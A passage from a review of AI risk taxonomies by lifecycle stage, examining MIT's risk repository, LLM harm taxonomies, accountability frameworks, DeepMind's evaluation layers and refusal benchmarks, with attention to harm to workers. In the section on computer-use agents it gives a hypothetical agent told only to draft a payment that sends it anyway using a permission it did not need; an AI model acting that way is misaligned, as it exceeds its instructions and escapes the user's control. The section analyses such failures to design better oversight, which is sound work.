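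Errors on that scale could greatly change the number of pre-deployment incidents, but most incidents would still be post-deployment. If the tool had misclassified 5% of the 958 incidents as post-deployment, the correct number of pre-deployment incidents would be about 70, more than three times the published figure. Post-deployment incidents would still make up 92% of the total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which presents the same tool's results, also lists only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment.

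Incidents enter a database at the stage where harm becomes visible, so the number recorded after deployment doesn't show how many began in development. When the CV tool rejects a qualified woman and a newspaper finds out, the reporter writes about the rejection, and whoever classifies the incident works from that article. The skewed ratings that caused the rejection are two years old by then, and the article may not mention them. If ten retailers bought the same tool, one faulty dataset could produce ten post-deployment incidents.

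The database's own counts support this reading. It classes 253 incidents as "lack of capability or robustness", a subdomain that includes failures from bugs and design errors, and another 115 as unfair discrimination. Surely more than 22 of those 368 began with something a developer did, and the official definition of pre-deployment even gives coding errors as its example. The tool seems to have recorded when the event happened rather than when its cause arose.

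Some harms also rarely become incidents. The database lists counts for five domains, which add up to 948 of its 988 incidents. If each incident has one domain, that leaves 40, or about 4%, for the other two (human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm). Those two domains hold 26% of the risks in the repository. Most harm to workers also belongs there, and reporters have no single event to write about when people's skills or pay decline slowly.

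Measuring how much harm begins in development requires tracing incidents back to their causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) takes a step in this direction with a taxonomy of 202 incidents that covers lifecycle stage, cause and responsible entity. Tracing causes takes more work per case, and many public reports won't contain the necessary information.

A test of the timing codes would also need many cases that experts had already traced to development, because two people labelling incidents at random, using each label as often as the database does, would agree about 94% of the time.

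### Governance documents by lifecycle stage

If most recorded risks and incidents come after deployment, one might expect lawmakers to concentrate there too. The MIT count of governance documents shows an emphasis on deployment and operation, which fits that expectation, but its reliability depends on the documents counted and the method used.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, took the documents from a 23 March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The snapshot has more than 1,000 documents, most of them from the United States, so we can't learn much from the result about what European law focuses on.

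CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* summarises a pilot in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used it on more than 950 documents, and later extended the work to over 1,000. Six documents may be enough to choose a model, but they are too few to show how often it mistakes one lifecycle stage for another. The researchers are still carrying out a systematic validation and rely on spot checks in the meantime.

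The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now warns against relying on its results for "governance failure", because the model doesn't identify that category reliably enough. Those results had made governance failure one of the most covered risks, and one of five that the documents recognise at all six stages. The model may have been confused because nearly every document in an archive of AI governance is about governance in some way. The error matters for timing because governance failure is the only subdomain that the repository's coders placed mainly before deployment.

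The other four risks that appear at every stage are security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. An engineer can look for all of these in a particular system. Societal risks get less attention, and in the pilot the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort was among the three least covered subdomains. The MIT researchers recommend more attention to socioeconomic questions during data collection and processing. This is good advice because people label the data at that stage, though the researchers don't develop this reason.

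### Why the mitigations aren't sorted by stage

When the same group moved from classifying risks to classifying mitigations (actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful), it tried lifecycle stages again but this time didn't keep them as the main headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) appeared as a draft in July, and Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) published a fuller account under the same title in December. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including 203 from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

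Starting with four of the documents, they tried five ways of grouping the mitigations:

- by step of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk
- by stage of the AI lifecycle
- by who carries out, enforces or is affected by the mitigation
- by the risk it addresses
- by whether it changes the technology or people's behaviour.

Lifecycle stages appealed to the group because it wanted to put together mitigations that similar people would carry out, at a similar time or by a similar process, so that a team could find its tasks in one place. A mixture of lifecycle stage and the split between technology and behaviour fitted the largest share of mitigations and became the first draft. After three rounds of revision, the group had four categories, none of them named after a stage: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability.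 These categories and their 23 subcategories covered 815 of the 831 mitigations.

Saeri and colleagues don't say exactly what was wrong with a purely lifecycle-based scheme, but one problem may have been that some measures, such as whistleblower protection, conflict-of-interest rules and oversight by a company's board, apply both before and after deployment. Their subcategories refer to stages only where this is useful, as in "staged deployment" and "post-deployment monitoring". They were also considering a split between pre- and post-deployment for testing and auditing, the largest subcategory with 127 entries. It ranges from benchmarks to bug bounties.

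Sorting by stage could also hide a remedy that works at more than one point of control. For example, the retailer might overlook the check on the CV tool's pass rates if it were filed under development.

The collection is less useful to a retailer than to a developer, because the 13 documents mostly address organisations that build and deploy the most advanced systems. According to the July draft, more work is needed on what purchasers and users could do. The collection is even less useful to data workers. No subcategory covers their pay or health, though one on societal impact covers employment in general. The data governance subcategory includes removing harmful content from data. Someone may have to look at that content to remove it, so a measure that protects users can injure the person who carries it out.

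The automated counts also call for caution because language models sometimes missed, merged or invented entries when the group used them to extract mitigations. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, but a human reviewed every suggestion, whereas no human has reviewed every code in the incident and governance data. Newer models may well do better than the 2025 models the group used, but that still has to be measured.

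### Five harms to workers and one timing code

The table below applies the repository's definition of deployment to the five harms to workers. The codes are one possible reading of that definition, and the right-hand column gives the timing of all the published risks in the subdomain nearest to each harm.

| Harm | Likely timing code | Nearest subdomain and its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay or injury among data workers | Pre-deployment for a new system, post-deployment for moderation of a live one | Inequality and employment quality: 11% pre, 74% post, 15% other |
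| Biased CV screen | Post-deployment if the source describes the rejection, pre-deployment if it describes the data | Unfair discrimination: 16% pre, 61% post, 23% other |
| Algorithmic management | Post-deployment | Inequality and employment quality, as above |
| Capability erosion | Post-deployment | Loss of human agency and autonomy: 0% pre, 67% post, 33% other |
| Lost or missing jobs | Post-deployment or other | Inequality and employment quality, as above |

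Pre-deployment is the correct category for harm to data workers who prepare a new system, since it happens before any end user has touched the product. But Slattery and colleagues discuss exploitative crowdwork in the same subdomain as unemployment and worsening jobs, where three-quarters of the risks are post-deployment. Somebody who looked only at the subdomain's total would conclude that harm to workers starts when employers install the software. The repository also has a subdomain for exposure to toxic content, but its definition refers to users, so it leaves out the psychological injury of labellers who spend the day reading descriptions of abuse so that users won't see them.

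Algorithmic management is the easiest of the five to classify as post-deployment, since a system has to be running before it can assign shifts or issue warnings. An exception would be a warehouse that constantly tracks its staff for a year to collect data for a scheduling system it hasn't built yet.

The "post-deployment" code is correct for capability erosion but leaves out most of what an employer would want to know. An accountant who stops checking an AI system's figures may still be able to spot a mistake after a month but not after three years, and the code is the same in both cases. NIST's profile has a separate dimension for time scale, which would record the difference.

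Job losses are the hardest to classify because the timing code is designed for one system with one deployment. Suppose an accounting firm starts using AI to prepare tax returns and stops recruiting trainees. A competitor that hasn't bought any AI also stops recruiting until it knows how many trainees it will need. Both decisions would be post-deployment under the definition, because the product is already in use at the first firm. But a graduate turned away by the competitor has missed out on a job at a firm with no AI system to inspect, retrain or switch off.

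## Lifecycle taxonomies for language models and agents

A timing code with two main values puts nearly every chatbot harm, from one insulting reply to the decline of an occupation, under "post-deployment". *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories for large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. It sorts harms into five groups, each with three subgroups, and describes the result as "aligned roughly" with the model's lifecycle.

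| Group | Subgroups |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Training data; environment and resources; labour and economic harms in development |
| Direct output | Bias and stereotyping; toxic, false or private content; errors and unreliability |
| Misuse and malicious application | Deliberately harmful content; deception; attacks on security and privacy |
| Societal and systemic | Economic disruption; damage to democracy and public life; unequal power and access |
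| Downstream application | High-stakes decisions; education; professional and creative work |

### Where the five groups came from

Chen and colleagues searched nine databases and search services for work published between January 2021 and June 2025, and selected 200 studies from 1,986 records. They limited the review to text-based models with at least seven billion parameters. They also mention ten interviews with safety engineers and policymakers, but their methods section doesn't describe the interviews, so it is unclear what they contributed.

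The search couldn't test whether harms naturally fall into these groups, because the authors chose their search phrases group by group. For example, they looked for labour harms by searching for "ghost work" and for "wage suppression" alongside labelling. This weakens the evidence for the scheme, but it also shows why a heading for development is useful, since a search without one might have missed the people who label data.

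The review's structure is more useful than its numbers. It reports that forty of its studies cover direct output, but later says that about 60% of the papers focus on it, which would be 120. Some references also don't seem to support the claims they are cited for. For a statement about trauma among people who filter graphic content, the review cites a paper on toxicity in vision-language models.

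### Four groups that all follow release

Only the pre-deployment group is named after a stage. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarize a woman's CV and the summary leaves out the two years she spent running a department, this is a direct output harm because the text is biased, and also a downstream harm because a hiring decision depends on the text. It would be misuse if the recruiter had asked the chatbot to make older applicants sound unsuitable, and a societal harm if thousands of employers relied on the same model and it disadvantaged the same kind of applicant each time.

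All four versions occur while people are using the model, but they differ in the feature used to classify them: the text, the setting, the user's intent or the number of people affected. NIST's profile records such features separately from lifecycle stage, listing human behaviour as a source of risk and reach as the risk's scope.

The taxonomy doesn't order its groups by cause and effect. A model produces text before anyone acts on it, and many such actions add up to an effect on society, yet the taxonomy lists societal harms before harms in particular applications. Misuse can also lead back to training because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an attacker can use a hostile prompt to extract private data that entered the model then. The pre-deployment group also includes water used after deployment, to cool data centres while a finished model answers questions.

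The authors discuss timing separately. Somebody may act on false medical advice within seconds, while a widening wage gap takes years to develop, so they recommend fast monitoring for the first and long-term policy for the second. That distinction would help an organisation plan, but it does not match the division into five groups.

### One translator in three groups

Harm to workers appears in three of the groups. Annotation labour is under pre-deployment, economic disruption is under societal harms, and professional and creative work is under downstream applications.

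A literary translator's published books might go into a model's training data without her consent. Her publishers might then use the model for first drafts and pay her less to correct them, so she takes piecework rating the model's translations to make up the difference. The missing consent and the poorly paid piecework are pre-deployment harms, and the lower fees come under professional work. Once economists measure the fall in demand for translators, her case also belongs under economic disruption.

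These harms are worth separating because they need different remedies. The company that commissions the ratings can raise the piece rate, but only the publishers can change her contracts, and an occupation-wide fall in demand may call for public support. However, a labour ministry would have to collect the harms from three places and avoid counting people twice. Freelance illustrators who lose work to image generators, for example, appear under both economic disruption and professional work, even though image generators fall outside the review's scope.

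Other harms to workers have no clear place in the taxonomy. The discussion of high-stakes decisions covers medicine, finance, aviation, criminal justice and public services, but not hiring, and none of the fifteen subgroups is about algorithmic management. Capability erosion is split between two headings, with obsolete skills under societal harms and the undermining of expertise under downstream harms. Chen and colleagues observe that deskilling gets less attention than rare but sensational dangers, but their own headings make it easy to overlook.

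### Accountability across the lifecycle

In *LAAF* (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use the same five groups to argue that somebody must remain answerable for a language model throughout its life. They built the framework from a review of 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents. They define accountability as a relationship in which a person or organisation has to explain its conduct to somebody who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

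Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that checking a system at one point isn't enough, because harms can appear long after the stage that caused them. Private data that a developer fails to remove before training, for example, can come out in a reply years later. The system also keeps changing. A provider may update the model or its safety filters, and a deployer may change its instructions or the documents it consults, so the version a regulator inspected may not be the one running a week later. No single organisation sees the whole system, either. They conclude that named people at each organisation must keep records, monitor the system and review incidents for as long as it is in use.

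The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't depend on the five groups. Constant updates would justify continuing accountability even if the lifecycle had only two stages. The paper's stated method is to sort harms by stage of origin, but it describes the five phases as "interdependent rather than sequential", so "phases" is hardly the right word for them.

When they come to assign responsibility, they replace the groups with four layers, ordered by distance from the model. Their example is a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs:

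1. The model's provider answers for which model and version the hospital is using, and for what the provider has disclosed about it.
2. The application's developer answers for the medical guidelines it retrieves and for marking uncertain statements.
3. A named clinician reviews the summary, overrides an unsupported sentence and records the reason.
4. The hospital keeps the record, looks for repeated problems and offers redress if a patient comes to harm.

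The layers help because each has an owner, unlike "direct output" and "societal harm". They also show a gap between the provider and everyone else. A hospital can't order the provider to change its model. It can only choose another, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues believe accountability most often breaks down at this boundary, which is plausible. But they also list the shortage of empirical evaluation among the main gaps in the literature, and they present LAAF as a synthesis that nobody has yet validated.

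The authors name exploitative annotation labour as a pre-deployment harm, but their table of actors describes an affected party as somebody who relies on the system's output, which doesn't cover the people who label its data. No layer assigns any responsibility to the labellers' employer.

LAAF also assumes that a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, may send an email or delete a file before a reviewer sees anything. For agents, the authors suggest replacing review with advance permission, limits on what the agent may do, and ways to interrupt it and undo its actions.

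### How a computer-use agent gains authority

Permissions are central to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that operate browsers, files and other software on somebody's behalf. The paper divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. For each stage, it examines what the stage shapes, which risks can first enter there, and which control could act earliest.

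| Stage | What it shapes | Risks that can first enter | Earliest useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The agent's learned habits and the kinds of action it can take | Unrepresentative examples; rewards for speed over caution | Better examples and rewards; safer actions |
| Deployment | Its connections to accounts, tools and permissions | More access than the task needs | Narrow permissions; separate sessions; safe defaults |
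| Operation | The course of a live task | Losing track of instructions; trusting misleading content | Checking results; asking a person before serious actions |
| Maintenance | Whether earlier checks still hold | Changes to the model, the software around it or its add-ons | Repeated testing; controlled updates |

Suppose a software firm trains an agent to process invoices. Recordings of human clerks would show it how people hesitate, confirm details and recover from mistakes, while artificially generated examples tend to show tasks going smoothly. An agent trained mainly on smooth examples, and rewarded for finishing in few steps, may learn to carry on when an invoice looks odd. This effect of rewards is an inference from research on training, which has not shown it directly. During testing, the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier in a mock ledger, so nobody loses money.

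Connecting an agent to an employer's bank account does not make it more skilled, but a wrong click can now send money to a stranger. This is why the paper describes deployment as "binding capability to authority". Suppose that, whatever its permissions, the agent misdirects one payment in 1,000 and handles 2,000 a month, so it makes two errors a month on average. If it may only draft payments, a clerk has a chance to catch both. If it may pay up to £500 at a time, the two errors can cost up to £1,000, and with a limit of £50,000 they can cost up to £100,000.

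A separate deployment stage therefore lets an investigator distinguish the firm's decision to reward speed from the employer's decision to set a high limit. If the investigator merged the two stages, both decisions would look like faults in the model. The separate stage also brings deployment context into a lifecycle taxonomy, because it shapes the accounts, tools and permissions around the agent. "Deployment" has a narrower meaning here than in the AI Risk Repository, where everything after the first use by end users is post-deployment.

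Many failures become visible only in operation. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to prepare a payment but not send it, and forty steps later the agent sends it. The agent may have learned in training to prioritize finishing tasks, it may have lost the instruction during a long task, or an update may have moved a button. Whatever went wrong, the agent could send the payment only because it had a permission that it didn't need for drafting. Under the framework, an investigator works backwards from the visible failure through these possibilities.

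For live tasks, Chen and colleagues list increasingly strict forms of oversight: keeping a log, checking each result, previewing the plan, confirming each step, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. They argue that the choice should depend on how much damage an action could do as well as how difficult the task is. For example, an invoice is easy to pay, but the payment may be impossible to reverse.

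The framework's rule for assigning problems to stages is less clear. A problem belongs to the earliest stage at which it materially entered or at which somebody could still have constrained it, and these stages can differ. The authors class persistent memory, which lets an agent carry information from one task to the next, as a deployment choice, but misuse of that memory during a task as an operational problem. Yet the employer could have prevented the misuse at deployment by switching the memory off. Recording the stage of origin separately from the earliest point of control would avoid the conflict. The authors do call their framework a heuristic and don't claim that incidents fall into exclusive classes.

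The framework is based on existing research and public descriptions of agents, not on tracing a set of real incidents, so it is not yet known how often it would lead an investigator to the right stage. It also starts from failures of the agent, so it misses harms that occur when the agent works correctly, such as a clerk being dismissed because an agent now pays every invoice correctly.

### Stage as a label

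A taxonomy can record lifecycle stage without using it for the main headings. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, list 24 hazards, by which they mean root causes of AI risk, such as incorrect data labels or a poor choice of model. Each hazard has three labels:

- **Stage** tells a team when to address it: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance.
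- **Mode** tells them how. Technical hazards have measurable tests and fixes, socio-technical ones such as discrimination also need human judgement about values, and procedural ones come from people's decisions and working practices.
- **Level** tells them where to act, either in the AI software or in the wider application around it.

Eight of the 24 hazards have more than one stage label. All eight are procedural, including poor documentation and an inappropriate degree of automation. Every technical or socio-technical hazard has exactly one. This suggests that a fault in the data or the model is easier to assign to a single stage than a bad decision, which people can make at one stage and fail to correct at the next. But the list was compiled around one industrial project, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

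Schnitzer and colleagues use the stage label as a filter. At each stage, a team first selects the hazards with that label, so at the scoping stage it would consider seven of the 24. This saves time but can delay useful discussion. They label data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives, as a hazard of monitoring and maintenance only, so a team that applied the filter strictly wouldn't discuss it until the system was running. But in their case study of a neural network that detects dangerous faults in power grids, they recommend preparing for foreseeable drift during development, for example by retraining the network on data from a new location.

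Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, also use lifecycle stage as a label, and organise risks by what an auditor can test. They work for Eticas, which sells AI audits. Their ten categories, such as privacy, reliability, and bias and fairness, contain 70 subcategories. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. They argue that no single taxonomy serves every purpose, because lifecycle stages suit developers, while auditors need categories of risk and policymakers need principles.

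Each subcategory also has a tag for data preparation, model training or the period from deployment onwards. The tag marks the stage where a risk "surfaces or is best assessed", though a risk may surface at one stage and be best assessed at another. For example, the subcategory for worse outcomes among protected groups is tagged only for deployment and after. That suits an auditor checking whom a CV tool actually rejects. But the firm that built the tool could have compared pass rates for men and women before selling it, and a pre-release review that relied on the tag would leave this subcategory out.

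A stage label is still more flexible than a stage heading. A taxonomy with a category for harm to workers could keep all the translator's problems together and label them with several stages. A labour inspector could then find the case under workers, and a developer could find it by filtering for data collection. Headings also don't guarantee a cleaner division. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe IBM's AI Risk Atlas as organised by lifecycle stage, but two of its five headings are "non-technical" and "agentic".

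When a taxonomy uses lifecycle stages as labels rather than headings, its developers have less reason to look for risks at every stage. *LLM Harms* has a heading for labour in development, and filling it meant looking for harm to annotators. Schnitzer and colleagues include incorrect data labels among their 24 hazards, but none of the hazards concerns harm to workers, including the people who label the data. Eticas covers unequal access to jobs, but none of its eight public categories is about working conditions, and deskilling belongs to a category that it hasn't yet published.

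These taxonomies' different purposes probably explain much of this. Schnitzer and colleagues wanted AI systems that work as intended, and Eticas measures how a system behaves, which doesn't show what a labeller earned. More detailed stage labels wouldn't fill the gap, because a harm has to be listed before anyone can label it.

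## Google DeepMind's three layers of risk

Tests based on a taxonomy can leave out harm to workers even when the taxonomy lists it. This happened with a list of language model risks from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory whose work many later taxonomies build on. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. A conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), renamed some of the areas. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) renamed them again and added three layers for evaluating each risk.

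| Area in 2021 | Example of a risk | Closest area in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model works badly in some languages | Representation and toxicity |
| Information hazards | A model reveals private data from its training text | Information and safety |
| Misinformation harms | A user follows false medical advice | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | A fraudster writes personalised scams | Malicious use |
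| Human-computer interaction harms | A user trusts a human-like chatbot too much | Human autonomy and integrity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Jobs disappear or get worse | Socioeconomic and environmental |

Most harm to workers belongs in the last row. In 2021 the researchers thought widespread unemployment was fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that language models would create a few well-paid jobs and many poorly paid ones. A customer service worker, for example, might end up checking a chatbot's replies all day, at a faster pace and with less human contact. The researchers marked this risk as "anticipated" and the environmental harm from running models as "observed".

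The 2021 report left out data workers because it covered the operation of language models, not their training. By 2023 the researchers had widened the scope, and they used underpaid annotation as their example of a socioeconomic harm. The three layers also include what this report calls deployment context, much of which the 2021 report had left out by excluding risks that depend on a specific application.

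### What each layer covers

An evaluation measures how an AI system performs or what effects it has, and somebody then judges the result against a standard. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what the evaluator studies:

- Capability evaluation covers the system and its technical parts in isolation, including its outputs, training data and safety filters.
- Human interaction evaluation covers the people who use the system or see its output. It examines whether the system works for their task, which groups it works for, and how it affects them.
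- Systemic impact evaluation covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system. The evaluator may study a national labour market or the care in one clinic.

Evaluators can study each of the six risk areas at every layer, which gives eighteen combinations. Human interaction, which was one of six risk areas in 2021, became a layer for studying every risk area.

The researchers use misinformation to illustrate the layers. Suppose two chatbots answer questions about where and when to vote (the numbers are invented). Chatbot A gets 5% of the answers wrong and chatbot B gets 10% wrong, so A looks safer in a capability evaluation.

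Researchers then watch people use both chatbots. A's answers sound certain, and users believe 60% of the false ones. B links each answer to the election office's website, and users believe only 20% of its false answers. A therefore misleads people in $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$ of cases and B in $0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%$. B is less accurate but misleads people less often because of how its makers present its answers.

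If voters ask A a million questions, they come away with 30,000 false beliefs. How many voters then miss the vote depends on things outside the chatbot, such as whether the election office posts everyone a card with the right address and whether local newspapers notice the errors. After enough stories about wrong answers, people may also stop trusting correct information about voting, an effect that no single conversation would reveal.

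### Context instead of time

Weidinger and colleagues say that the layers have no chronological order. An economist can forecast a model's effects on translators before it comes out, and a developer can repeat a capability test years after release. The layers also influence each other. For instance, annotators' opinions and backgrounds affect the data that developers use to adapt a model, so society shapes its capabilities.

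A layer therefore records how much of the surroundings an evaluator takes into account, while the timing code in the MIT AI Risk Repository records when a risk occurs. For example, if annotators read violent text to prepare a new model, the harm to them is pre-deployment in MIT's scheme. DeepMind's researchers put surveys and interviews about such harm under human interaction, alongside studies of users who rely too much on a chatbot.

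The boundaries between layers are gradual. When a tester gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the instructions are evidence about its capability. The effort required is evidence about the human interaction layer, because it indicates how hard it would be for a criminal to get the same instructions.

Each layer also has a group well placed to study it. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) gives model developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability. Application developers and public authorities are well placed to evaluate human interaction, and a broader group of public stakeholders can assess systemic impact. This division of expertise is sensible, but the last group has no obvious leader and often lacks the data. A labour ministry studying what was happening to translators, for example, might need usage records from the AI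 company and payment records from publishers. A developer could also use the division as an excuse to evaluate only capability, although Weidinger and colleagues think that developers often have some control over how effects at different layers interact.

### Most evaluations stop at the model

In 2023, researchers collected published evaluations of generative AI and sorted them by layer. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact.

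For this first version, the team and its reviewers gathered the evaluations they knew of by 10 October 2023, an approach that probably favoured the benchmarks AI researchers use themselves. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, using academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the documentation of well-known models. Their search terms included "social impact" and "human-computer interaction". They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, which also dealt mainly with capability. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to result only from which evaluations the team already knew of.

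Both versions counted an evaluation only if somebody had already applied it to generative AI, which excluded older research on automation and employment. A benchmark and a study of a whole labour market each count once, even though a developer can rerun the benchmark every week. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their breadth. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, but 23% of them measured bias through links between gender and occupation, such as a tendency to assume that nurses are women. Such a test can detect a stereotype, but it doesn't show whether an employer's CV tool rejects qualified women.

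Socioeconomic and environmental harm was one of the areas with few evaluations. Those that existed were more likely than most to study people or society, which is appropriate because a model's output doesn't show whether its annotators were paid fairly. Rauh and colleagues attribute the general imbalance partly to AI researchers' familiarity with automated benchmarks and partly to access, since outsiders can query a commercial model much more easily than they can inspect its training data.

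These counts predate most of today's AI agents, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates all three layers unchanged. Other researchers have extended the layers to agents in the workplace. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* uses a similar but simpler division between model evaluations and "contextual" evaluations. The latter cover both human behaviour and wider effects.

Recent work mostly argues for more evaluation in context, without showing how much already takes place. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that measurements must apply to real-world performance. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* points out that checking individual replies can reveal toxicity or bias but misses harms that develop over many conversations. One such harm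 is capability erosion. An accountant who accepts answers without checking them may gradually lose skill, even if each answer is correct.

The people who study models and the people who study harm in society also tend to work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers had long studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field, and its ratings put 95.4% in the category of disengagement. Many of these papers may have had a narrow technical subject, so the figure doesn't measure hostility. It does suggest that a safety researcher who wanted to evaluate harm at work would find few examples to follow in either field.

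### How a risk list became a refusal test

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used DeepMind's 2021 list to build a test of language models' safeguards, made up of 939 questions and requests that a responsible model shouldn't simply comply with. The researchers had GPT-4 write candidates, then revised or removed those that weren't clearly risky. They gave the final set to six models and judged the 5,634 responses. They counted a response as safe if the model declined, disputed the question's assumption, or gave general advice with suitable warnings.

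The set has 248 questions on information hazards, 243 on malicious uses, 176 on discrimination and toxicity, 155 on misinformation and 117 on interaction between people and chatbots. It has none on automation, access and the environment. Wang and colleagues say they dropped that area because they were testing text-only models that couldn't operate other software.

This explanation is weak because DeepMind's list was also about language models, and a model needs only text to do a translator's work. The question format is a better explanation. The 2021 report illustrates its other risks with short invented exchanges between a user and a model, but has none for the sixth area because, according to a footnote, those risks don't come across well in a question-and-answer format.

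Suppose a publisher asks a model to translate a novel. Nobody would want the model to refuse, but if the translation is good enough, the publisher may stop hiring translators. A refusal test can't detect this harm, and a translation benchmark would give the model a higher score for the quality that causes it.

The format also narrows the dataset's coverage of the remaining harms. Its 95 questions on stereotypes and unfair discrimination include ones asking why a particular ethnic group is lazy. A recruiter who asks a model to rank 160 CVs has asked nothing offensive, so a model could handle all 95 questions perfectly and still rank women too low. Over-reliance shares a category of 67 questions with mental health crises, but an accountant who relies on a model and slowly forgets how to check a tax return may never send a message that looks like a crisis.

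Wang and colleagues had good reasons for their design, since they wanted a low-cost, public test and people can judge a refusal more reliably than a long answer. They also acknowledged that choosing questions this way might skew the set. But they described their taxonomy as comprehensive, and it can't be, because it leaves out a sixth of the areas it started with. A developer could report a high score as evidence of general safety without having to disclose that the test omits unemployment, pay and working conditions.

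### Ten papers in 18,000

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI companies and researchers overlook deskilling, one form of capability erosion. It also covers addiction to chatbots. To measure the neglect, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched two collections for keywords.

One set consisted of technical reports and similar documents on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. The researchers read the passages that matched their keywords to check that the terms had the relevant meaning. The companies regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content and false information, and paid growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons. They said much less about deskilling and addiction.

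The other collection contained titles and abstracts from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, and more than 2,000 of them concerned AI safety. Only 10 concerned threats to cognitive and mental health, and the search found none on deskilling.

The only search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could have missed a paper on "skill atrophy". The researchers also had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they say they were interested in the general trend. That trend would hold despite a lot of error. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, there would have been only about 100 on cognitive and mental health, roughly 5% of the number on safety.

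Some researchers do study deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss a medical journal study by Budzyń and co-authors in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after regular exposure to AI assistance. In another study, Shen and Tamkin found that novice software engineers with access to AI understood code less well and were worse at finding errors. Unlike the doctors, who seem to have lost a skill they already had, the novices may never have acquired these skills. Both studies are human interaction evaluations in DeepMind's sense, and testing the model alone would have missed both effects.

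The wider evidence is still thin. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that most studies rely on self-reports from one point in time, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused the decline. Many also cover narrow groups or older systems.

Their explanations for the neglect include regulation, commercial incentives, pressure to publish and the AI industry's influence over universities. They also suggest that an offensive sentence is easier to identify than a slow decline in someone's abilities. They admit that the list rests largely on their own perception, but the last explanation fits what happened in Do-Not-Answer. Their own study leaves out socioeconomic risks, so it offers evidence about capability erosion but not about how often safety researchers study lost jobs or falling wages.

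### Whether safety belongs to the model

If context decides whether a capability causes harm, testing a model by itself might seem the wrong approach altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to this position in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the model that wrote the email did not have access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly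 be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

The same problem arises in algorithmic management. A manager may ask a model for a letter warning a warehouse worker about slow performance. The worker may have neglected the job, or the tracking software may have counted a toilet break as idleness. The request could be identical in both cases, so a model given only the request can't determine whether the letter is fair.

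Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about models that mostly produced text for other people to use. An AI agent that writes the phishing email, builds a fake login page and collects the passwords has much more of the context, and its developer can train it to stop. This weakens the phishing example, though a criminal can still split the job between several systems so that none handles the whole scheme.

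The main argument on the other side is that a general-purpose model has no single context to evaluate. Suppose that 5,000 businesses build products on one model that sometimes reveals private data from its training text. If each has a 90% chance of noticing and blocking the leak, about 500 products will still expose people's data. The developer can deal with the problem once for all of them, and can also do things that its customers can't, such as removing the data before training. Weidinger and colleagues recommended this in 2021, along with training methods that protect privacy and limits on who can use the model. EU law also places some duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models.

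In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Cullen accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor make important points, but objects to blanket statements that rule out either kind of measure.

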